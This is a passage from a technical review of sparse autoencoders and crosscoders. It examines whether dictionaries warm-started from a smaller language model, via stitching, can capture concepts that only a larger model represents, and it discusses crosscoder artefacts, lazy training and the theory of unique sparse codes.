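score = (activation of the latent) × (how much its decoder direction favours the actual next token)

and then correlated the scores of the two versions across many tokens. A high correlation means that the latent activates in the same places and has a similar effect on predictions in both models.

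They also sorted the latents into structural and semantic ones. Another language model rewrote each sentence five times, keeping the grammar and punctuation but replacing the content. For example, "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". A latent was structural if it activated on the original and all five rewrites, as one for the last comma in a list would. Latents that activated on only some of the six versions, such as one for food, were semantic. This method misclassifies some latents, because the rewrites often kept words like "But", so a latent for "But" would count as structural.

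Structural latents mostly transferred well. Many semantic latents transferred very well, but many others transferred very badly. The Pythia and Gemma pairs showed a similar pattern. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models may use most of their additional dimensions for increasingly specific semantic concepts, while the basic mechanisms for processing language stay much the same.

That is plausible, but the paper also gives a simpler explanation. The stitch tends to lose rare directions, and semantic latents activate less often than structural ones, so some semantic latents might transfer badly only because they are rare.

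The experiment also cannot detect concepts that only the larger model represents, because every latent it tests came from the small model's dictionary. A latent that transfers badly may stand for a concept that the larger model lacks, encodes differently, or encodes in a direction that the stitch lost, but in each case the small model represents that concept.

A second experiment tested whether the stitch can carry the concept of a language. Chen and colleagues averaged the difference between a model's activations on text in another language and on its English translation. They added this direction to the activations while the model answered English prompts, and counted how often it replied in the other language. The table gives the percentage of replies in the target language for seven of the 20 languages they tried.

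| Language | 2B model, own vector | 9B model, own vector | 9B model, vector from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81 | 85 | 83 |
| Spanish | 74 | 80 | 69 |
| Swedish | 69 | 79 | 31 |
| Greek | 85 | 87 | 4 |
| Czech | 42 | 55 | 0 |
| French | 83 | 9 | 69 |
| Latvian | 50 | 0 | 0 |

Both models clearly represent Greek, but the stitch failed to connect the two representations. The smaller model's own vector made it reply in Greek 85% of the time, so the Greek result is not evidence that only the larger model has the concept. The same is true of Bulgarian, Czech, Estonian, Slovak and Slovene. For each of these languages, both models' own vectors worked on roughly a fifth of the prompts or more, while the transferred vector worked on 1% or fewer.

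The likely reason is that the stitch was trained on mostly English web text. Languages more common on the web did transfer better overall. This trend is less clear than it looks, because Chen and colleagues included languages such as Latvian, where the 9B model's own vector never worked, and scored them as complete failures of transfer. A model's own vector is not always a good standard either, since in French the transferred vector worked far better.

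If a latent for Greek text transferred as poorly as the steering vector did, the larger model's dictionary would start without a working latent for Greek, even though both models represent it. Warm starts could therefore miss rare concepts that both models share, as well as concepts that only the larger model has.

The information may still be recoverable. Chen and colleagues trained simple classifiers on a few of the small model's latents and applied them to the transferred latents. These classifiers did badly on tasks about code and language identification, but after retraining on the same transferred latents, they did about as well as classifiers built on the larger model's own dictionary. So the transferred latents still carried useful information, but their activations had changed too much for the original classifiers.

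### Learning one dictionary for two models

To find concepts that only the larger model represents, a method has to look at both models from the start. A crosscoder does this. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced it as a sparse autoencoder that reads the activations of several layers or models at once and rebuilds all of them from the same list of latents. For a small model's activation x and a larger model's activation y at the same token,

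z = ReLU(E₁x + E₂y + b)

x̂ = D₁z + c₁

ŷ = D₂z + c₂

Latent i has one strength, zᵢ, but two decoder directions, one in each model. A latent for Belgium should have a substantial direction in both. If only the larger model represents irony, the irony latent needs a direction in the larger model and none in the smaller one, so training should shrink the unnecessary direction to zero. The relative decoder norm measures this:

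relative norm = (length in larger model) / (length in larger model + length in smaller model)

A value near 1 marks the latent as exclusive to the larger model, a value near 0 as exclusive to the smaller one, and a value near 0.5 as shared.

Lindsey and colleagues first used the method to compare Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model. Out of 1 million latents, between four and five thousand were exclusive to each model, and these formed groups clearly separate from the shared latents. But most of the exclusive latents had no obvious meaning, and later work showed that a clear separation can be an artefact of training.

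### How crosscoders mislabel latents

The original crosscoder uses an L1 penalty, which penalizes each latent in proportion to its activation strength multiplied by the total length of its two decoder directions. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) identifies two ways this penalty makes shared concepts look exclusive to one model.

They call the first one complete shrinkage, and it is a risk when one model represents a concept more faintly than the other. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the larger model and 0.1 in the smaller one. As in an ordinary sparse autoencoder, the penalty lowers each estimate by λ/2, but never below zero. With λ at 0.2, the estimate is 0.9 for the larger model and exactly zero for the smaller one. The relative norm is therefore 1, so the latent appears exclusive to the larger model, even though the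 smaller model represents the concept at a tenth of the strength.

The second is latent decoupling. A crosscoder can split a concept that both models share into two latents, each exclusive to one model, without increasing the penalty, because the total decoder length does not change. Minder and colleagues found pairs of latents that pointed in the same direction, even though one was marked as exclusive to the base version of Gemma 2 2B and the other to the chat version.

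To detect both errors, they measured how strongly each supposedly exclusive latent was present in the base model's activations. They found the multiple of the latent's chat-model contribution that best fitted the base model's activations, then did the same for the chat model's activations. If the base multiple divided by the chat multiple is near zero, the latent is exclusive to the chat model, and if it is near one, the latent is equally present in both models. Most of the 3,176 latents that an L1 crosscoder had marked as exclusive to the chat model failed this test.

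Replacing the penalty with BatchTopK fixed most of the problem. BatchTopK keeps a fixed number of the strongest activations across a batch of tokens. It doesn't penalise decoder length directly, and splitting a concept into two latents uses two of those places instead of one. Most of the latents that a BatchTopK crosscoder marked as exclusive passed the test. These latents also mattered for behaviour. Adding the most exclusive half of a set of 3,176 latents to the base model's activations and running the result through the chat model's upper layers closed half of the gap between the two models' predictions over the first few words of a reply. The least exclusive half closed only 6%.

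This test depends on the base and chat models having the same width and nearly the same coordinates, so that a direction from one is meaningful in the other. Comparing two model sizes would require fitting a new direction in the smaller model for each latent.

Crosscoders also make the opposite mistake and miss concepts that are exclusive to one model. A latent for a shared concept lowers the reconstruction error in two models, while a latent for an equally common and equally strong exclusive concept lowers it in only one, so training favours the shared concept when latents are scarce. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) studied this bias using artificial activations whose true concepts they knew. Of the 2,048 concepts, 102 were exclusive to one of two artificial models. Exclusive concepts appeared later in training than shared ones in every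 type of crosscoder they tried.

They saw a similar bias in real models. In a comparison of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3-8B, the 500 latents most weighted towards Llama had an average relative norm of 0.89, so even these were still partly connected to Qwen.

Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, report the same bias but with weaker evidence. They trained two five-layer models on the same data: a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token, and a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters on each token. A standard crosscoder marked many latents as shared even though their two decoder directions had a cosine similarity near zero. Chaudhari and colleagues took this as a sign that the crosscoder was overestimating shared structure. But the two models were trained independently and need not use the same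 coordinates, so a concept they share could easily have unrelated directions in each.

Their improved crosscoder learned 18,940 shared latents, 3,226 exclusive to the dense model and 910 exclusive to the mixture of experts. The mixture of experts had more parameters in total, but the two models used the same number on each token. Exclusive latents can therefore appear without a size difference like that between Gemma 2 2B and 9B. A study of model size would need a control, such as a crosscoder trained on two models of the same size that started from different seeds.

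### Reserving latents for each model

Jiralerspong and Bricken dealt with the bias towards shared concepts by reserving some latents for each model in advance. In their dedicated feature crosscoder, a latent reserved for Llama can read and reconstruct only Llama's activations, so training no longer pushes it towards shared concepts.

On the artificial data, this design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder did. The advantage was greatest when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts, which is probably the usual situation in real models. The design also produced more false positives. Some reserved latents represented shared concepts, and others matched no concept. This is expected because the reserved latents will learn something even if the two models have identical concepts. The researcher chooses the number of reserved latents, so it is not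 an estimate of how much the models differ.

Jiralerspong and Bricken used the dedicated crosscoder to compare Llama and Qwen, and found a Qwen latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and a Llama latent for American exceptionalism. Strengthening or suppressing the Qwen latent changed how Qwen answered questions about sensitive topics in China. A standard crosscoder found only one broad, less exclusive version of the Qwen latent. When they compared GPT-OSS-20B with a distilled 8B model, they also found a latent exclusive to GPT-OSS-20B for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. These concepts probably reflect how the developers trained the models more than the models' size.

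To check that the latents were exclusive, they used a linear map to transfer each latent's direction to the other model, then steered both models along that direction. Another language model compared the effects and gave each latent an exclusivity score, with a maximum of 5 for completely different effects. Latents from the dedicated crosscoder often scored 5, while many of the supposedly exclusive latents from the standard crosscoder scored 1.

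But Chen and colleagues' language experiment shows that this check can mistake a shared concept for an exclusive one. The Greek vector from Gemma 2 2B had almost no effect in the 9B model, so it would have received a high exclusivity score even though both models represent Greek. A low score is good evidence that a concept is shared, but a high score could just mean that the map is poor.

### A larger dictionary is not a larger model

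Even if latents could be matched perfectly, a new latent would not necessarily come from a new concept in the model. Leask and colleagues showed this by keeping the model fixed and changing only the dictionary's size. They trained eight dictionaries on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and inserted latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. They called this SAE stitching, though it involves no map between models.

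If inserting a latent reduced the reconstruction error, the smaller dictionary had been missing that information, and the latent was novel. If the error increased, the dictionary was now counting the same information twice. Leask and colleagues called this a reconstruction latent, because it could replace one or more existing latents. Testing every combination would have taken too long, so they used a shortcut based on the decoder directions. A latent counted as novel if its cosine similarity to every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. (For dictionaries trained on Gemma 2 2B, they used 0.4.)

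Each larger dictionary contained both novel latents and reconstruction latents. Adding the novel latents and then swapping in the reconstruction latents gradually turned the dictionary of 768 latents into one of 12,288, and reconstruction improved on average at each step. The language model was the same throughout, so none of the novel latents came from a change in what the model represented.

Reconstruction latents can also make a dictionary look richer than it is. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can use six latents, one for each colour and shape, and describe a blue square with two of them. A larger dictionary can use nine latents, one for each combination, and describe the blue square with one. The sparsity penalty favours the second arrangement, even though its three extra latents add no new information.

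*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) describes a similar pattern. Many latents in small dictionaries have a match in every larger dictionary, and common latents are more likely to have one. Larger dictionaries keep about the same number of broad latents and add a long tail of specific ones. A larger model with many new, specific concepts could produce the same pattern, so a long tail of specific latents could come from either a larger model or a larger dictionary.

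Giving both models dictionaries of the same size does not solve the problem, because Gao and colleagues found that larger models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error. The larger model's dictionary would probably be less complete, and the comparison would miss some of that model's concepts. It would be more convincing to find a concept in the larger model that no dictionary of any size captures in the smaller one.

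### Comparing models from one family

Few studies compare what models of different sizes represent, and several of them vary other things along with size. *ScopeSAE* (2026) reports that the number of interpretable latents rose from 433 in Qwen2.5-0.5B to 14,022 in Llama 3.1 8B, or about 32 times as many latents in a model with 16 times as many parameters. But these models come from different families, and the number of latents allowed to be active on each token also rose with the model's width, so the increase is only weak evidence of the effect of model size alone.

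There is also some evidence that larger models represent the same concepts more cleanly. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), Dravid and colleagues found that groups of neurons that recur across models respond to fewer things, and more selectively, as the models grow. An inherited dictionary should handle this change well, since its latents would need to be refined rather than replaced.

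The stitching results of Chen and colleagues suggest that the smaller model also represents some things that the larger model does not. They used the down stitch, an affine map, to feed the larger model's activations into the upper half of the smaller model. If the larger model's activations had contained everything in the smaller model's, in a form that an affine map could extract, the smaller model could have predicted about as well as usual. Instead, its next-token loss rose by 0.61 for the Pythia pair, 0.28 for GPT-2 and 0.21 for Gemma. This does not prove that the larger model lacks any of the smaller model's concepts, because it may represent the missing information at another layer or in a nonlinear form. But it is a reason to doubt that the larger model simply adds new concepts to those of the smaller model.

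The most direct comparison of model sizes is a brief experiment by Lindsey and colleagues. They trained a single crosscoder on ten layers from each of three models of increasing size, so each latent had 30 decoder lengths. They then used a standard method for factoring tables of positive numbers to find four recurring patterns in these lengths. One pattern covered the early layers of all three models, and another covered the late layers of all three. In the middle layers, the smallest model had its own pattern, and the two larger models shared the fourth.

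Lindsey and colleagues took this as a sign that "qualitatively new representations emerge" in the middle layers as models grow, but they called the analysis very preliminary and did not examine which latents were responsible. Their crosscoder also used the L1 penalty, so some of the split could come from shrinkage or decoupling. The smallest model's separate pattern is a reason to suspect this, because its middle-layer latents should have appeared in the larger models too if those models kept all the old concepts and added new ones. Either the larger models replaced some of those concepts, or the crosscoder failed to match them across models.

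## How far does further training move a warm-started dictionary?

A converted dictionary starts with only the small model's latents. It can learn concepts specific to the larger model only if further training changes some of those latents enough. The gradients for a single latent show when this is likely.

### What one training step does to a latent

Let y be an activation of the larger model, ŷ its reconstruction, and r = y − ŷ the error. Latent i has an encoder direction wᵢ, an offset bᵢ and a decoder direction dᵢ. Its score is wᵢ·(y − c) + bᵢ, and its strength zᵢ equals the score when the latent is active and zero otherwise. One step of gradient descent on the squared error, with step size η, changes an active latent as follows:

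change in dᵢ = 2η zᵢ r

change in wᵢ = 2η (dᵢ·r)(y − c)

change in bᵢ = 2η (dᵢ·r)

The decoder direction moves along the error, so the rank limit need not last. The encoder direction moves along the activation, by an amount that depends on how much of the error lies along the decoder direction. Chen and colleagues rescale every decoder direction to length 1 after each step, so only the part of the error perpendicular to a decoder direction can turn it.

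All three changes are zero for a latent that is off, including one whose score is positive but not among the top k. Chen and colleagues' Pythia dictionaries had 32,768 latents and k = 64, so each token trained about 0.2% of the dictionary.

A single training step is weak evidence of where a latent ends up, because steps from different tokens partly cancel. Suppose that 1% of mentions of Belgium are ironic in the earlier toy example, where Belgium is on the first axis and irony is on the third. The error on those tokens pulls the Belgium latent's decoder direction towards the third axis, but once the direction has any irony component, the error on the other 99% pushes it back. These effects balance at (1, 0, 0.01), about half a degree from the start.

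The training push on the encoder to read the irony axis is even weaker. Averaged over all mentions of Belgium, it is proportional to the square of the ironic share, or about 0.0001. A latent can easily move outside the small model's dimensions, but one that already represents a concept moves very little when a new concept only occasionally accompanies the old one.

### Rare concepts that no inherited latent detects

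Suppose a concept is rare and no inherited encoder direction responds to it. When the concept occurs, the active latents are responding to other things. Training turns each one slightly towards the error, but later tokens without the concept turn it back. The offset c trains on every token, but it only absorbs the concept's average contribution, which is tiny because the concept is rare. No latent comes to represent the concept, because none is active mainly when the concept is present.

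In practice, a new concept's direction will usually overlap a little with some inherited encoder direction. Whether that latent can become a detector for the new concept depends on what else activates it. Suppose the latent fires equally strongly on its old concept and on the new one, the two concepts have perpendicular directions, and the new one accounts for a share q of its activations. If the encoder stays fixed, the decoder settles at

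d = (1 − q) × old direction + q × new direction

With q at 10%, this mixture still has a cosine similarity of 0.99 to the old direction. The similarity falls below 0.7 only when the new concept accounts for about half of the latent's activations. A real encoder would also adapt and might eventually separate the two concepts, but the calculation suggests that training can most easily repurpose latents that rarely activate on the larger model, perhaps because the stitch lost the concept they used to detect.

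A cold start has an advantage here, since its latents have no established roles at first. But frequent concepts produce most of the early error and tend to take up latents before rare ones do.

These obstacles come largely from the encoder. That limits how far we can rely on the encouraging result in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, where warm and random starts reached the same optimum, because the algorithm in that experiment has no trained encoder. For each input, it solves for the combination of latents that best explains the activation, so it can use any latent whose decoder direction helps. In a sparse autoencoder, a latent with a useful decoder direction gets no training if the encoder never activates it.

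### Inherited dead latents

Dead latents are an obvious source of spare capacity for new concepts, but they get no gradient from the reconstruction loss. The down stitch makes the larger model's activations resemble the small model's, so a latent that never fired on the small model often won't fire on the larger one either.

Conversion reactivates some dead latents. In the pretrained dictionaries that Chen and colleagues converted, the share of dead latents fell from 5.2% to 2.9% for the Pythia pair but rose from 1.5% to 3.5% for the Gemma pair. Dead latents were a bigger problem in their own training runs, which left out the auxiliary loss. The small model's larger dictionaries had more dead latents, the converted dictionaries tended to inherit them, and the warm-started runs ended with more than the cold-started ones. They suggest that restoring the auxiliary loss could fix this, but they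 did not test it.

Omitting the auxiliary loss matters more for new concepts than for explained variance. This loss trains dead latents on the leftover error, which in a warm-started dictionary should contain much of what only the larger model represents. Without it, the dictionary loses its most direct way to turn an unused latent into a new feature. The dictionary also has fewer working latents than a cold-started one of the same nominal size, so it could miss concepts even if its live latents moved freely.

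The auxiliary loss might not revive every dead latent. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) distinguishes two ways a latent can be dead. It may have positive scores that never rank among the top k, or its score may be negative on every input. In either case the latent's encoder gets no gradient, so the latent can revive only if something else in the dictionary changes.

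In Simon and colleagues' experiments on artificial activations, latents that had lost the competition revived fairly quickly as the active latents' strengths fell. Latents with negative scores revived only as the shared offset slowly moved, and when the researchers froze the offset, these latents never revived. The usual auxiliary loss does not help them either, because it applies ReLU first and so passes no gradient to a latent with a negative score.

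Reviving a latent does not guarantee that it will represent a real concept. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) compares several training methods on data with known features. One method left only two latents dead but still recovered the features less accurately.

### Why do inherited latents turn so little?

Chen and colleagues found that, in their dictionaries of 32,768 latents for Pythia 160M, inherited latents turned less than randomly started ones. For each latent, they computed the cosine similarity between its starting and final decoder directions. They removed dead latents from the plot because their similarities cluster around 1. This makes the plot easier to read but leaves out the latents that stayed closest to their starting directions.

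Geometry gives good reason to accept their explanation that the stitch places latents close to their final positions. In 768 dimensions, the closest of 32,768 random directions typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.15 to a given concept's direction. After a cold start, some latent typically has to turn about 80 degrees before any latent points along that concept, whereas a correctly converted latent hardly has to turn.

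Anchoring would also produce this measurement. A converted dictionary soon reconstructs the common parts of each activation well, leaving a small error spread over many rare concepts. The gradient on each latent is then weak and changes direction from token to token, so the latent may stay where it is even if training from a cold start would have led it to represent something else.

Both explanations could be right for different latents. A latent for Belgium may stay put because it was already correct, while a latent that mixes two of the small model's concepts may stay put because training cannot easily split it.

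The amount a latent rotates limits how far it can have moved into the larger model's additional dimensions. For the Pythia pair, a converted decoder direction starts inside a 512-dimensional subspace. If its final cosine similarity to that start is s, at most 1 − s² of its squared length can lie outside the subspace. At s = 0.9 the limit is 19%, whereas a random direction in Pythia 160M has on average a third of its squared length outside. Measuring the share outside the subspace directly would be better evidence about new concepts than total rotation, because a latent can rotate a long way without leaving the small model's dimensions.

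### Do the error curves cross?

If anchoring were severe enough to affect reconstruction, a cold start would eventually overtake a warm one. Chen and colleagues did not train for long enough to see whether this happens, but they fitted lines that one can extend. They took the lowest reconstruction error that their runs reached at various levels of compute C and fitted

error ≈ A × C^(−β)

separately for cold and warm starts. On a plot with logarithmic axes, this is a straight line with slope −β. The two lines meet at

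C = (A_cold / A_warm)^(1 / (β_cold − β_warm))

The table gives their coefficients, the crossing points these imply, and the range of crossing points consistent with the rounding of the published coefficients.

| Larger model | A and β, cold start | A and β, warm start | Crossing point (FLOPs) | Range from rounding alone (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 41.2 and 0.16 | 18.5 and 0.14 | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ | 3 × 10¹¹ to 9 × 10³⁴ |
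| GPT-2 medium | 42.3 and 0.15 | 5.0 and 0.10 | 3.5 × 10¹⁸ | 2 × 10¹⁵ to 2 × 10²³ |

Taken literally, the Pythia lines cross at about twice the estimated 1.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs of a full training run, after which the cold start would have the lower error. But the crossing point depends on the difference between two small exponents, which Chen and colleagues report to only two decimal places. If the true difference is 0.03 instead of 0.02, the lines cross long before the end of a normal run, and if it is 0.01, they cross at an unreachable level of compute.

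The steeper slope of the cold-start lines is more robust, since it holds in both models despite the rounding. It means the warm start's advantage shrinks as training continues. Any head start becomes less valuable as both runs approach their best achievable error, so the shrinking advantage is not evidence of anchoring.

Two straight lines with different slopes have to cross somewhere, even if the real curves level off and merge. Chen and colleagues offer the fit only as an approximation for visualization. They left out the irreducible error, the floor that remains however much compute is used, partly because they had too few high-compute runs to estimate it. They also argue that the floor should in theory be the same for every initialization, so it can be ignored when comparing the two lines. But severe anchoring would appear as a higher floor for warm starts, so they are assuming that it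 doesn't occur, which is what one would want to test.

### Lazy training

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, suggest that cold-started dictionaries, which this section has so far treated as free to move, may not move very far either. They trained a JumpReLU dictionary on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with about 160 active latents per token. After 5% of training, explained variance had reached 0.80, close to its final value of 0.86, while most decoder directions were still near their random starting points. After 10%, explained variance was 0.82, and the similarities between decoder directions and their starting points still clustered at around 0.8 or higher.

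Korznikov and colleagues call this lazy training, a term from neural network theory for learning that lowers the loss through small adjustments to the initial weights. If they are right, much of a dictionary's performance comes from choosing well among a huge number of nearly random directions, and only a little from finding the directions the model uses.

Their direct evidence covers only the first tenth of training. Latents may turn much further after that, and some certainly do. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries of 3,072 latents on GPT-2 from different seeds, and about 47% of the latents in one run had a counterpart in another with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. These matches require some latents to move far from their starts. For any direction in the first run, the nearest random latent in the second typically starts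 about 83 degrees away, and a similarity of 0.7 corresponds to 46 degrees. A latent that closes this gap must turn at least 37 degrees, which brings its similarity to its own start below about 0.8.

So lazy training can't describe all of a GPT-2 dictionary. It may better describe the dictionaries that Korznikov and colleagues trained, which had 32 latents per dimension instead of four.

### Freezing a dictionary near its start

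To find out how much the movement matters, Korznikov and colleagues restricted it. They trained dictionaries of 73,728 latents on Gemma 2 2B under three kinds of restriction:

- In the frozen decoder, the decoder directions stay at their random starting values, and only the encoder and offsets learn.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, the directions can move, but after each step the training code moves any direction back whose cosine similarity to its start has fallen below 0.8.
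- In the frozen encoder, the encoder directions stay random, while the thresholds and the decoder learn.

The soft-frozen limit allows each direction to turn by about 37 degrees. This gives it almost no freedom in 2,304 dimensions, though it would be a lot in three. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the probability that any of the 73,728 latents starts close enough to reach a given concept's direction is less than 10⁻³¹⁵.

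They scored the dictionaries on explained variance, interpretability, probing and causal editing. To measure interpretability, they had a language model describe a latent from the texts that activate it most, then had a second copy use the description to predict whether the latent activates on other texts. The probing test measured how well a classifier could detect a concept, such as a person's profession, from one latent or from five. In the causal editing test, they changed latents to alter one fact while preserving others, for example to make the model place Paris in Japan without changing which language it says Parisians speak. The table shows the probing, editing and explained variance scores for BatchTopK dictionaries at layer 12, averaged over three seeds.

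| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

(The frozen decoder here draws its random directions from a distribution with the same covariance as the activations. With uniformly random directions it explained only 0.430 of the variance.)

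The soft-frozen decoder explained 0.79 of the variance, compared with 0.85 for full training. For interpretability, the abstract gives 0.87 against 0.90, and the main text gives 0.88. Tightening the limit to a similarity of 0.95, or about 18 degrees, reduced explained variance to 0.691 but lowered single-latent probing only from 0.659 to 0.637 and causal editing only from 0.728 to 0.681.

Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that the restricted dictionaries "match" fully trained ones. The headline figures for probing and editing, 0.69 and 0.73, come from two different restricted dictionaries, and neither did well on both tests. On probing with five latents, the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.723 and the fully trained dictionary scored 0.849. Full training also gave significantly higher explained variance in all 30 comparisons across models, layers and types of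 restriction, and significantly better single-latent probing in 21 of them. The results do establish that a dictionary can get respectable scores even when hardly any of its latents point in the right direction.

### Why the usual scores would not reveal anchoring

The soft-frozen decoder was forced to stay close to its random starting directions, yet its explained variance fell by only about 0.07 and its interpretability score by 0.02 or 0.03. A 0.07 drop in explained variance would still be noticeable in a careful comparison with a cold start, because seeds differ by only about 0.001. But random directions are about the worst place to anchor a dictionary. A warm-started dictionary would be anchored to the small model's directions, most of which probably correspond to something real in the larger model too, so it could stay just as close to its start and lose far less on every score.

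The second experiment by Korznikov and colleagues shows that a dictionary can have large flaws that explained variance doesn't reveal. They built artificial activations with 100 dimensions from 3,200 known features, about 20 of which were active at a time. In the more realistic version, the most common features occurred on about one input in 16 and the rarest on about one in 300,000. They trained four types of dictionary, each with 3,200 latents and about 20 active per input to match the data.

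TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka dictionaries (Matryoshka nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones) all reached an explained variance of about 0.71. TopK recovered 43% of the true features, while the other three recovered only 7% to 9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent. Two dictionaries with about the same explained variance can therefore differ by a factor of five in how many features they find. The features they miss are mainly rare, and many concepts that only larger models represent are probably rare too.

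The three weaker types did badly even when every feature was equally common. They explained about 67% of the variance, but BatchTopK found only 3 of the 3,200 features at a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK found 99.9% of the features.

Chen and colleagues used TopK for their warm starts, which is somewhat reassuring. But even TopK missed more than half of the features in the realistic version, and its advantage may not extend to language models. On Gemma's activations, restricted TopK dictionaries stayed competitive with a fully trained one, as the other types did. The artificial features were also independent of each other, unlike real concepts. Researchers who use a cold start as the reference in a test for anchoring would have to allow for everything the cold start itself misses.

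Delisle and Tan identify another way explained variance can mislead. In many language models, a few tokens, often the first in a text, have enormous activations that all point in nearly the same direction. A dictionary that reconstructs this direction accurately can score very well even if it reconstructs everything else badly. Their dictionaries for Qwen2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained.

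This probably did not distort Chen and colleagues' scores much. The small-model dictionaries they evaluated left 11% to 21% of the variance unexplained, whereas Delisle and Tan's dictionary for GPT-2, with the outlying tokens included, left less than 0.5%. But anyone who compares warm and cold starts on a model with such tokens should report the error outside the dominant direction separately.

### Changing only the starting point

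Experiments that change only the initialization give the most direct evidence that training does not always erase the effects of the starting weights, though none of them transfers a dictionary between models.

Simon and colleagues changed the shared offset. In some models, the average activation is large compared with the variation around it. If the offset starts at zero, latents that point away from the average have negative scores on every input and are dead before training begins. Starting the offset at the centre of the activations prevents this.

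The researchers tested the centred start on ESM3, a protein model. They measured reconstruction error and also counted how many of 187 known biological concepts had a matching latent. A dictionary with 8,192 latents matched 73 concepts from the ordinary start and 127 from the centred one. Even a centred dictionary with only 2,048 latents matched 100. The starting values made a large difference to which concepts the finished dictionary contained.

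The effect would probably be much smaller for the models that Chen and colleagues used, because centring made little difference to dead latents in GPT-2 and Pythia. Where centring does matter, warm starts may have an advantage. The stitches map one model's average activation approximately to the other's, so a converted dictionary starts out roughly centred on the larger model's activations. A cold start with its offset at zero could then miss more concepts than the warm start.

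Delisle and Tan changed a single latent. In GPT-2, about 97% of the variance at the layer they studied lies along the dominant direction. One latent could in principle represent this direction, but a TopK dictionary typically uses about 65 latents that each point partly along it and whose other components cancel. Delisle and Tan call these latents tiles, and each seed produces a different set.

They then repeated the training, but started one of the 3,072 latents exactly along the dominant direction and left it free to move. The table gives the medians over ten seeds after 20,000 steps. Content error is the share of variance outside the dominant direction that the dictionary fails to reconstruct.

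| Start | Tiles | Live latents | Content error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 65 | 2,864 | 0.149 |
| One latent along the dominant direction | 1 | 2,106 | 0.165 |
| Same, with that latent held in place | 0 | 1,879 | 0.174 |
| Standard, with twice as many latents | 64 | 4,852 | 0.131 |

Changing one starting direction removed nearly all the tiles, but it also reduced the number of live latents by about 760 and raised the content error by 11%. Further training did not undo any of these changes. Doubling the dictionary's size reduced the content error but left the number of tiles almost unchanged, so the tiles did not come from a shortage of latents.

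The result also complicates the argument about rotation. The altered latent started in a correct position, since the dominant direction is a feature of GPT-2's activations, yet the rest of the dictionary became worse at reconstructing everything else. An inherited latent can therefore stay in place because its position is already correct, while the dictionary as a whole ends up worse than it would have from a random start.

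This is an extreme case, since few directions hold close to 97% of the variance, and an inherited latent for Belgium would influence its neighbours far less. The tiles could still matter for warm starts. A stitch preserves high-variance directions best, so a small model's tiles would probably survive the conversion, and several warm starts from one small dictionary would all begin with the same tiles. If those runs agreed with each other, the agreement might come from their common start, so it would not show that the larger model's activations allow only one solution.

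## Does theory guarantee the same dictionary from every starting point?

A warm start would save time and could never cause anchoring if a larger model's activations allowed only one good dictionary and training always found it. Dictionary learning, a field of signal processing and statistics older than language models, has theorems of roughly this kind, which prove that sparse data can determine a dictionary completely. But the dictionaries that Chen and colleagues trained do not meet the theorems' assumptions.

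It is easy to confuse three different guarantees:

- Code uniqueness means that, for a known dictionary, only one sparse combination of latents produces each activation.
- Dictionary uniqueness, or identifiability, means that only one dictionary fits the data, apart from reordering and rescaling its entries.
- Convergence means that the training algorithm actually arrives at that dictionary.

Anchoring can occur if either dictionary uniqueness or convergence fails. If several dictionaries fit the data equally well, the starting weights may decide which one training finds. If only one fits best, training may still fail to reach it and stop at a worse dictionary closer to its start. A failure of code uniqueness has a different effect. Two dictionaries with identical directions can then activate different latents on the same token.

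### When is a sparse code unique?

The pentagon dictionary from the earlier example, with five latents in two dimensions, does not have unique codes. One unit each of latents 1 and 2 gives the activation (1.309, 0.951), and so do 2.618 units of latent 1 plus 1.618 units of latent 3. Both codes are equally good under TopK with k = 2, since each uses two latents and leaves no error. An L1 penalty would favour the first, because its strengths add up to 2 instead of 4.2.

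The classical condition for unique codes, which *Stop Probing, Start Coding* credits to Donoho and Elad (2003), depends on the dictionary's spark, the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. Directions are linearly dependent if some weighted sum of them, with weights not all zero, equals zero. The pentagon's five directions have a spark of 3, because any three directions in a plane are dependent and no two of these five are parallel.

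If the spark is greater than 2k, no activation has two different codes with k active latents. If two such codes gave the same activation, subtracting one from the other would leave a combination of at most 2k latents that adds up to zero, so the spark would be 2k or less. The pentagon's spark guarantees unique codes only for k = 1.

Computing the spark of a large dictionary is infeasible, so researchers often use mutual coherence instead. The coherence μ is the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two latents, and codes are unique if

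(2k − 1)μ < 1

This is because no combination of 2k latents can then cancel out. The latent with the largest coefficient can't be fully offset, since each of the other 2k − 1 latents offsets at most a fraction μ of it, and these fractions add up to less than the whole.

*Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) gives the weaker condition (k − 1)μ < 1, but the pentagon is a counterexample. Its coherence μ is 0.809, so it satisfies the condition at k = 2, yet the activation above has more than one two-latent code.

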